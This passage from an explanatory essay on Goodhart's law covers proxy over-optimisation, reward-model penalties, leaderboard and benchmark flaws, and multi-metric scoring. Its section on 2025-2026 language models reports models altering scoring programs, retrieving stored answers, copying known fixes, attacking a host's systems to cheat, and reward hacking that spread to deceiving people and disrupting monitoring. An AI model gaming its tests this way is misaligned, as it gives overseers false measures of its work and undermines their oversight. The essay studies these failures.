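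In their second example, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and errors tend to be larger when it is lower. Very high scores then come mostly from options with almost no value, so the expected goal falls towards zero, the worst value possible. It falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter. Doubling the cut-off score divides the expected goal by about four in one version and by about eight in another with a lighter tail. When huge errors are rare, they are likely only for the very worst options, so a huge error is stronger evidence that the option is bad.

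El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which strict enough selection on a metric pushes the expected value of the goal down without limit. The metric's error looks harmless by the usual measures, because it averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are most likely for the worst options.

| Relationship between goal and error | What happens to the expected goal as selection gets stricter |
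|---|---|
| Unrelated, both bell curves | Keeps rising |
| Unrelated, goal has a maximum, error has an exponential tail | Rises, then levels off |
| Unrelated, error has a much heavier tail than the goal | Rises, then falls back to its starting average |
| Related bell curves, proxy positively correlated with goal | Keeps rising |
| Related, with the most extreme errors on the worst options | Can fall below its starting average |

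It is not enough in any of these cases to know that the proxy is imperfect. It is also not enough to know how heavy the tail is, unless the error is unrelated to the goal.

### Penalties for moving too far

Developers who train a language model on a reward usually subtract a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from its starting version. The penalty is meant to keep the model's answers close to the kinds the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely if the reward model's error is heavy-tailed.

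Suppose a strange answer scores a million points, and the starting model gives it once in a billion times. If training raises that to once in 10,000, the average reward rises by 100. The KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.001, because the model behaves as before 9,999 times out of 10,000. If rewards followed a standard bell curve, raising their average by 100 would require a divergence of at least 5,000. With heavy-tailed error, a model can therefore earn arbitrarily high reward for almost no penalty, while its answers are no more useful than before.

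Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though it only means that the model is no better than at the start. They point out that these policies are just some of those with high reward, and that training may not find them. They prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the goal as high as one likes.

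They then checked the tails of the score distributions of two real reward models, a small one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the chatbot's text roughly followed a bell curve. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

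Sampling rarely finds the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. The best text they found was so improbable that giving it 1 per cent of the time would produce a divergence of about 13 while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. They found no trick of the kind described in the proof.

This result is encouraging, but it covers only two fairly small models. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the rewards rather than the errors, and light-tailed rewards usually, but not always, mean light-tailed errors. A sample of 16,000 would also probably miss a glitch that occurs once in a million answers. They add that errors in practice seem to depend on the goal, so their reassuring theorem may not apply even where the tails are light. If light tails turn out to be typical of reward models, this dependence probably causes the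 declines that other researchers have measured.

### Does ignorance justify assuming the worst?

Maier and colleagues draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same mathematics, which is that harm is the "plausible default". They argue that harm is avoided only if the error has a thinner tail than the goal. They think this is unlikely, because the error can grow in any direction that the proxy does not constrain.

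The condition about tails doesn't quite follow from the theorems. If the goal and the error follow unrelated bell curves, the goal keeps rising even when its tail is no thicker than the error's. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, a thinner tail makes the outcome worse. The pessimistic case would be stronger if it relied on dependence between the goal and the error. When a system gets its high scores by using up something the proxy omits, the largest errors will occur where the goal is lowest.

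Maier and colleagues also make the tail sound harder to investigate than it is. In the glitch example, an expert who read 300 ordinary answers would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing no glitch. But if the expert read 20 answers, each the highest-scoring of 10,000, about 13 would contain it. Optimisation brings the worst errors to the top, where they are easier to find. Experts can therefore come across these errors even though they are rare. The errors may still be too subtle for experts to recognise, and Maier and colleagues have the stronger argument on that point.

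Not knowing the shape of the tail isn't evidence that it is heavy, and the evidence from Kwa and colleagues is mixed. Heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world, but the reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. The measured curves are probably the best reason to expect an eventual decline. But that expectation is empirical, and the same experiments show that people can sometimes predict the curve when they have a better metric to compare the proxy with.

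People can plan for the worst without believing it is likely. Maier and colleagues are mainly worried about people permanently losing control of advanced systems. If the possible harm is that large and irreversible, even a 5 per cent chance would justify a strict limit on optimisation. By contrast, a company whose summarising tool gets worse can restore last month's version. So the argument for caution depends on the stakes, and it would apply even if most proxies were benign.

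They suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity. But nobody can say how large the margin should be without knowing where results start to get worse. Setting a useful limit requires some information about the goal, or at least about how the system behaved before optimisation.

### What each kind of limit requires

| Limit on optimisation | What someone has to know |
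|---|---|
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | How large a penalty to set, and that no rare error is big enough to be worth paying it |
| Early stopping | How far the proxy and the goal can disagree, or when the goal starts to fall |
| Random choice among high-scoring options | How often the starting system makes serious mistakes |
| Penalty for reaching unusual situations | How often the system reaches each situation, and that proxy and goal are correlated at the start |
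| Stopping when things get worse | Whether the goal is rising or falling, and why |

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty was no better than early stopping. It led to higher proxy scores at a given divergence from the starting model, but not to higher gold scores. They warn that this may depend on the details of their training setup. Aouad and colleagues propose that the divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, of which one in a hundred is relevant to a new question, this gives a divergence of about 8. However, their model simplifies what makes a comparison relevant, and nobody has measured this for a real system.

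The case for early stopping also has a geometric version. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) represent everything a system could do as a solid shape with flat faces, and results can start to get worse when optimisation reaches a face. Suppose the proxy rewards going east and the goal rewards going east and north equally. In open ground, every step east helps both. When the system meets a wall, it can only get further east by sliding along it, one step east for every two steps south. Each slide raises the proxy by one and lowers the goal by one, so it would be best to stop at the wall. But if the wall ran one step south for every two steps east, sliding would still help. Someone who doesn't know the goal's direction can't tell whether sliding would help or hurt without some limit on how far that direction can differ from the proxy's.

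The quantiliser, which Taylor proposed in 2016, needs less information about the goal. It takes the options that a trusted starting system would produce, keeps the top-scoring 1 per cent, say, and picks one at random. At that cutoff, no option can become more than 100 times likelier than it was under the starting system. If the starting system makes a disastrous mistake once in a million times, the quantiliser makes it at most once in 10,000 times, however wrongly the proxy scores it. In the glitch example, picking at random from the top 1 per cent gives an average goal value of about 1.9, whereas always taking the top-scoring of 100,000 answers gives zero.

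This guarantee is attractive because it holds even when errors depend on the goal. But it is only as good as the starting system, and it covers choices only one at a time. An agent that makes a thousand choices in a row has a thousand chances to go wrong, and a mistake that is harmless once might be disastrous when repeated. Relying on the guarantee also means giving up large gains if the proxy is good. Without the glitch, the best of 100,000 answers would have averaged 3.1.

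Small changes in behaviour can also have large consequences. A self-driving car that turns the wheel slightly differently at one moment may leave the road. Kwa and colleagues report that Laidlaw and colleagues found penalties on changes in actions could be ineffective for this kind of reason, and proposed penalising changes in the situations that a system reaches. The car would then receive a large penalty for being in a ditch, where the starting system almost never went. However, Kwa and colleagues say that their objection to KL divergence applies to situations as well. If a rare situation brings an enormous reward, a system can visit it occasionally and still receive only a very small penalty.

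Neth's proposal, which he calls "chill optimization", is the simplest. People optimise the best proxy they have, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better proxy before continuing. They need only an overall sense of whether things are improving, not a measure of how much. This doesn't guarantee any gain, since results might get worse from the first step. Neth adds that in public policy, laws or institutions may keep a target in place after people have noticed the damage.

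How well this works depends partly on how steep the decline is. On the curve *d*(1 − 0.2*d*), someone who notices only at *d* = 3 has lost 4 per cent of the peak gain. In the glitch example, going from 1,000 answers to 10,000 loses about half of the peak gain. Gao and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which, in some settings, behaviour changed abruptly as optimisation increased. In such a setting, a developer who checks at intervals could see steady improvement at one check and serious damage at the next.

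## Language models and the tests they learned to game, 2025 to 2026

Developers rely on benchmark scores to decide when to stop training and which model to release, so a misleading benchmark can hide the decline they are trying to avoid. Language models have weakened two safeguards that protected the image benchmarks and Kaggle contests. Their training text can include published test questions, and many models work as agents that run programs and edit files, sometimes on the computer that holds the tests.

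A score can rise without any gain in ability if a developer publishes only the best of many results, if the answers were in the training data, or if the model earns the mark without doing the task. Only the last of these is reward hacking.

### Publishing only the best score

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operators turn these votes into a score for each model, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of their contests, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51 per cent.

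In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million contests and 243 models. They found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only one score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs.

This is the same problem as with the lucky image classifiers, and here the luck comes from the limited number of votes. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, an AI company where several of them work. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

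LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so chance easily explains a gap of 17. It also rejects a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* because the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. The paper reports that result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

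LMArena is right that one pair of scores proves little, but when scores are this uncertain, picking the highest of several gives an inflated result. If 27 identical models all had scores as uncertain as those of the Cohere copies, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's lower figure is compatible with this, since more votes mean smaller errors. Either way, luck alone would raise a model's apparent win rate by less than three percentage points, which could move it past several close rivals but would not make a poor model look excellent.

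Larger gains would have to come from real differences between versions. LMArena considers this a benefit because the site then helps companies find their best model. But the version that Arena visitors like best may not be the best for other purposes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated imitation of the Arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The added Arena data brought limited benefits on other tasks.

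LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6 per cent correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena. That is weak support, because a correlation across existing models might not hold after training on Arena data, which is the kind of breakdown Goodhart described.

Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score and limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. LMArena did not agree to either, but said it would state explicitly that any company may test several versions. If a company had tested more than ten at once, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. New votes correct for luck, but they cannot correct the score of a model that suits only Arena visitors.

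### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of programming ability after OpenAI released it in August 2024. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports about open-source programs. The model gets the report and the program as it was before the bug was fixed, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. The benchmark was already a corrected version of an older one, since OpenAI chose the 500 problems after engineers had checked 1,699 of the older benchmark's problems for faults.

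By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Most commonly, in 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests required some detail of the original fix. One test required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

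OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not describe the whole benchmark. That share is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. If all of these were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, barely more than the best model scored.

Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The model's written reasoning on one of them included a setting that the tests required but the problem did not, along with the version of the program that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem word for word.

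The two defects make each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the problem doesn't mention, good solutions fail, but a model that has memorized the original fix passes. Once models can solve nearly all the sound problems, further gains depend increasingly on memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark but did not estimate how many points leakage had added, so much of the earlier improvement may have been real.

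OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher then reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent of the set. A separate review, with five engineers on each task, found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent.

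A model that passes 80.3 per cent of the tasks fails only about 144, so it must have passed at least 56 of those 200 broken ones. The same review found only about 30 broken tasks with tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. To pass the others, the model probably had to guess the missing details, remember them or find them.

There is some evidence that models have passed coding tests by finding existing solutions. Artificial Analysis, a service that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the programs' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that the software company Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewing model judged that 63 per cent of the successes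 relied on finding a known solution. It may have misjudged some attempts, but the problem would be minor only if that figure were far too high.

*Why machines will still not rule the world*, from October 2026, attributes the failure of these benchmarks to Goodhart's law. It notes that when SWE-bench Pro was released, leading models scored about 23 per cent on it, while comparable models scored above 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. It concedes that harder tasks explain part of this gap. The July audit makes the comparison even less informative, because strict or unclear tests would also have lowered the scores on SWE-bench Pro.

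Optimisation did not cause most of the faults that OpenAI found. A test that requires a function name the task never mentions was as defective when the benchmark was released as it was two years later. Such defects mattered less when models failed most tasks, because most of those failures were genuine. Leakage fits Goodhart's law better, since the score was more informative before the answers got into training data. But developers would probably have trained on such popular programs even if nobody had built a benchmark from them.

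### Passing the test without doing the task

Exploiting the grader is different because the model does it while taking the test. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases in which models altered the scoring program or retrieved a stored answer instead of solving the problem. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found such behaviour in 0.7 per cent of o3's attempts at HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was about 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it at some point in every attempt.

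METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring program there. The tasks may also have been harder, and the model ran with different supporting software. Both rates may be too low, because METR's two ways of finding suspicious attempts each missed cases the other caught when METR compared them on another model.

Misunderstanding what people wanted does not explain the behaviour. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also tried adding different instructions to one task, with 20 attempts for each wording, and Rogero reprints the results. With the original wording, o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of attempts. The rate was still 80 per cent when METR asked it not to cheat, and 95 per cent when METR asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended. With two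 other wordings, the rate was 70 per cent. With so few attempts, chance could explain all these differences.

o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tasks. METR infers that the model learned to cheat in training, where similar tricks had presumably been rewarded.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating more neatly by changing the tests in two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, so that they contradicted the written descriptions of the problems. For example, a description might require an answer of 2 while the test accepts only 3. They told the models to follow the description, so a model could pass the tests only by cheating. When they changed one expected answer in each problem, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench problems but only 2.9 per cent of those from LiveCodeBench.

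They then tried various changes on problems with two tests that contradicted each other.

| Change | Model | Problems from | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | o3 | LiveCodeBench | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
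| Option to stop and ask for human help | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | o3 | SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but models then solved fewer of the original problems, which can be solved without cheating. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those problems and prevented some kinds of cheating.

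METR's instructions had little effect, but some of those in *ImpossibleBench* had a very large one. One likely reason is that METR mostly told the model what not to do. The strictest instructions in *ImpossibleBench* gave the model an acceptable alternative, which was to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The option to ask for help also gave it an alternative, though this had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The loosest instructions asked the model both to follow the description and to pass every test, which was impossible, so some of the cheating under them may have been due to the contradiction.

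### Eleven hours or 270

Cheating can also make a model's ability impossible to measure. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon. If the horizon is ten hours, the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

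The estimate depends on how METR treats those attempts. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats successfully on four. The second column below gives its success rate under each rule, and the other two give METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
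|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 70% | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this underrates a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for work it did not do. The model cheated on so many of the long tasks that excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative ones. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

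Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest of three estimates puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would suggest a huge leap. METR does not consider any of the three robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is a reasonable judgement, but it replaces a failed metric with others that models may also have gamed.

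OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What else a model learns from cheating

In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a study of how learning to cheat on tests affects a model's other behaviour. According to Rogero, it found that learning to reward hack made models far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

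The researchers got better results by explicitly telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. A model that exploits a test is then following its instructions, so training does not reward it for breaking rules. Rogero adds that nobody understands well why this works.

The new instruction can reduce the wider damage even when the flawed tests and the rewarded trick stay the same, so optimising a flawed metric does not by itself explain that damage. But the instruction does not fix the original problem, because the model still gets full marks for work it has not done.

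Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculation prompting did not always work. They trained models on small sets of bad examples, such as computer code with security flaws, which earlier research had shown could make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Inoculation prompting removed the harmful answers to standard test questions, but they returned when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present in experiments closer to Anthropic's method of training.

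Mixing good examples into the training data had a similar weakness. When the data was 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent harmless chat, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent when the researchers told it to format its answers like code. The standard questions are also a metric, and they left out code, the one setting in which the model had learned to misbehave.

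### Whether abler models cheat more

Rogero's review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, covers studies with mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. We would expect them to if optimisation pressure were all that mattered. Cursor found that more capable models cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating in more capable models overall, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models did less reward hacking.

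These studies used different tasks and definitions. *ImpossibleBench* also counts only successful cheating, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest. The general trend in its results may therefore partly reflect how well models cheat rather than how often they try, which makes the improvement among the Claude models more impressive.

The contingency side has good evidence here. The same model cheated on the same problems 92 per cent or 1 per cent of the time, depending on its instructions. Test designers could nearly eliminate cheating by hiding the tests. OpenAI found the faults in both benchmarks, and it says better models now make such faults easier to find.

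The other side can point out that the repairs did not last long. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified, a correction of an earlier benchmark, for 18 months and endorsed SWE-bench Pro for about five. Blocking one way to cheat may also lead a capable model to look for another. Rogero describes agents that found ways around restrictions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Someone checking only the test's files for weaknesses would not have anticipated the attack.

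The evidence so far suggests that designers can greatly reduce a known kind of cheating, but a low rate under one set of conditions is weak evidence of how a more capable model with more freedom to act would behave. A falling rate would also be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed anything worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and outside evaluators could not rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

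## Using several metrics instead of one

A pupil who has memorised past papers may pass the exam but struggle in an interview. Many people who worry about metrics therefore recommend using more of them. Kaplan and Norton (1992) proposed a "balanced scorecard" for businesses. Financial figures describe the results of a company's past actions, so Kaplan and Norton added measures of customer satisfaction, internal processes and innovation, which they thought would drive future profits. They compared the scorecard to the dials in an aeroplane cockpit. The comparison also shows why the measures should not be averaged into one score, since a pilot needs to know altitude and fuel separately.

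Kaplan and Norton wanted to give managers a fuller picture. Likierman (2009), in *The five traps of performance measurement*, gave another reason to use several metrics: "it's a lot harder to game several of them at once". His example was the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billed hours and switched to seven criteria, including quality of work, integrity, mentoring and contribution to the community. Thomas and Uminsky quote this passage to support using a "slate of metrics", and they advise against reducing the slate to a single score.

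That advice is hard to follow even at Clifford Chance. A bonus is a single sum, so someone had to combine the seven criteria, with or without a formula. The firm also couldn't count integrity the way it counted hours, so it was partly replacing a metric with judgement. Thomas and Uminsky cite no evidence about how the lawyers responded.

### Why several metrics might be harder to game

Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, argues that different metrics usually require different behaviours, which partly conflict. A trick that raises one score may therefore lower another.

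Suppose an essay has to pass three checks, on vocabulary, facts and argument, and each check wrongly passes one bad essay in 100. If the checks' mistakes are independent, only one bad essay in a million passes all three. But if all three wrongly pass the same essays, one bad essay in 100 still gets through, the same as with a single check.

The essay-grading software that Thomas and Uminsky criticise already used several metrics, which is the remedy they propose. But these all described the surface of the text, so sophisticated gibberish could satisfy them all at once. England's hospital ratings covered about 50 kinds of targets, and hospitals still gamed them. Adding a metric helps when it detects gaming that the others miss, but a longer list doesn't guarantee this.

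Using several metrics can also reduce neglect of things a narrower score would leave out. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, art counts for nothing. Adding even a crude measure, such as hours spent in art classes, would ease the pressure to cancel those classes. He thinks such measures can be very useful because schools quickly exhaust the easy gains on what is already in the score. But he also notes that rewarding attendance may fill a classroom with pupils who sleep through the lesson. The theorem about omitted features still applies to anything that none of the metrics cover.

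### How to combine them

Suppose a company has three versions of an assistant that answers medical questions. It scores each version out of 10 for correctness, clarity and caution. Caution here means how reliably the assistant tells people to see a doctor when they need one.

| Version | Correctness | Clarity | Caution | Average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 2 | 7.0 | 2 |
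| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 5 | 6.7 | 5 |

If the company picks the highest average, it releases A. If it compares the versions by their worst scores, it releases B. If it requires at least 5 on every metric and then picks the highest average, it releases C. The metrics are the same each time, so only the rule for combining them determines whether patients get the assistant that seldom tells them to see a doctor.

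Averaging isn't always reckless, because the company can change the weights. If caution counts twice as much as each of the other scores, C has the highest average, and if it counts four times as much, B does. But someone has to choose the weights, and a careless choice of units can set them by accident. If the company scores caution out of 100 and leaves the other two scores out of 10, it would choose B by average and A by worst score, the reverse of before.

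The rules also have different effects when a model is trained to score well on them. Under an average, training can sacrifice whichever metric is easiest to offset with gains in the others. The worst-score rule prevents that, but it rewards only improvements to the weakest score. If the caution test were faulty and never gave more than 6, raising correctness from 6 to 9 would not improve the company's overall score.

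Manheim recommends using some metrics to set a minimum standard instead of maximising them, since many failures come from optimising a metric too hard. The drawback is that a minimum gives nobody a reason to exceed it. English ambulance trusts, for example, aimed for 75 per cent and no more. Someone also has to know where to set the minimum.

Leaving the scores uncombined keeps the most information. People can then reject some options without agreeing on any weights. For example, they could reject a version that scored 5, 5 and 4, because B scores higher on every metric. Choosing between A, B and C still takes judgement, though, and a training program can't stop for a person's judgement at every step. It needs a rule for which small changes count as improvements. Developers can follow Thomas and Uminsky's advice when they compare finished models, but can hardly follow it while training one.

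### Repairing a health-care score

American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, organisations apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The programme was for the patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the next year. Patients in the top 3 per cent of predicted cost automatically became candidates for the programme.

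The researchers studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software's cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, but at the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including poverty, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. Because of the gap, software that predicted costs accurately was bound to underrate Black patients' needs, even though its developers had excluded race from the data.

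To see how much the choice of metric mattered, the researchers trained three new predictors that differed only in what they predicted.

| What the software predicted | Share of all costs that fell in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
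| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of predictor nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group that would get help. A developer who looked only at accuracy might have thought the choice hardly mattered, because each predictor did reasonably well on the outcomes it had not been built to predict.

The software's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. The manufacturer and the researchers kept the data and the training process but replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biases of this kind "are fixable".

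This is probably the contingency side's best example of a repaired metric. People found what the proxy was missing, changed it, and measured a smaller gap. But the 84 per cent figure is based on chronic conditions, and the new index included health, so it was judged on something close to what it was built to predict. Recorded conditions also depend on who sees a doctor, which was the problem with the stroke study. The laboratory tests and blood pressure readings that Obermeyer and colleagues used to confirm the original bias would be a tougher test of the new index.

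It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from using several metrics. Predicting only chronic conditions raised the Black share from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent, so a single better metric can make a large difference. Nor do we know whether the index would withstand gaming, because the gap between cost and need existed before anyone used the software, and patients weren't trying to raise their scores. If hospitals were paid for every patient who qualified, they would have a reason to record more conditions.

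The same hospital provides a small test of letting a person weigh the metrics. Doctors received alerts based on the score, saw information from patients' records and insurance claims, and could then decide whom to enrol. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable. Picking the patients with the most predicted conditions from those same groups would have given 26.9 per cent. The doctors corrected little of the bias, even with the extra information.

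Developers may be able to find such problems early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* (2025) re-examines the choice between costs and chronic conditions, and reports that a diagnostic method called AEquity could identify the less biased option using data from only 1,024 patients. The contingency side needs advance checks like this, but someone still has to think of the better option and collect data on it before the method can identify it.

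### Several reward models

Developers who train language models have similarly combined the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five small reward models instead of one. As in the original, a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. The five small models learned from the same comparisons but started from different random settings. In some experiments the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human raters often disagree on about that share.

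They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty is a multiple of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the five scores from their mean. The table uses invented scores and a penalty of half the variance.

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
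| Decent answer | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Poor answer that fools one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Poor answer that fools all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If only the first two answers are available, the mean picks the poor one and the other two rules pick the decent one. Coste and colleagues found much the same pattern. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With those noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75 per cent over the average single reward model.

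Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

The last row of the table is the most worrying, because no rule can detect a mistake that all five models make. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports several such mistakes. The researchers used real human preferences and built one type of ensemble from models that differed even in their initial training on general text. These models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but when the researchers used them to choose the best of 16 answers, two such models picked different answers more than half the time.

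That variety helped in a test on summaries that used the largest reward models. Instead of training on the reward models, the researchers used them to choose the best of many summaries. A larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the starting model's in 85.3 per cent of cases with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble whose members shared their initial training, and 90 per cent with the more varied ensemble.

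But when Eisenstein and colleagues looked at what reinforcement learning had done to the answers, they found habits that every member of the ensemble had rewarded:

- An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists. Only about 8 per cent of the answers in the human comparisons had that format, and raters had not favoured it.
- Summaries trained for quality became twice as long and copied more of the original text.
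- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimisation can produce answers so unlike the reward models' training data that the models all make the same wrong guess about them. Disagreement between the models is then low for the answers where a warning would be most useful.

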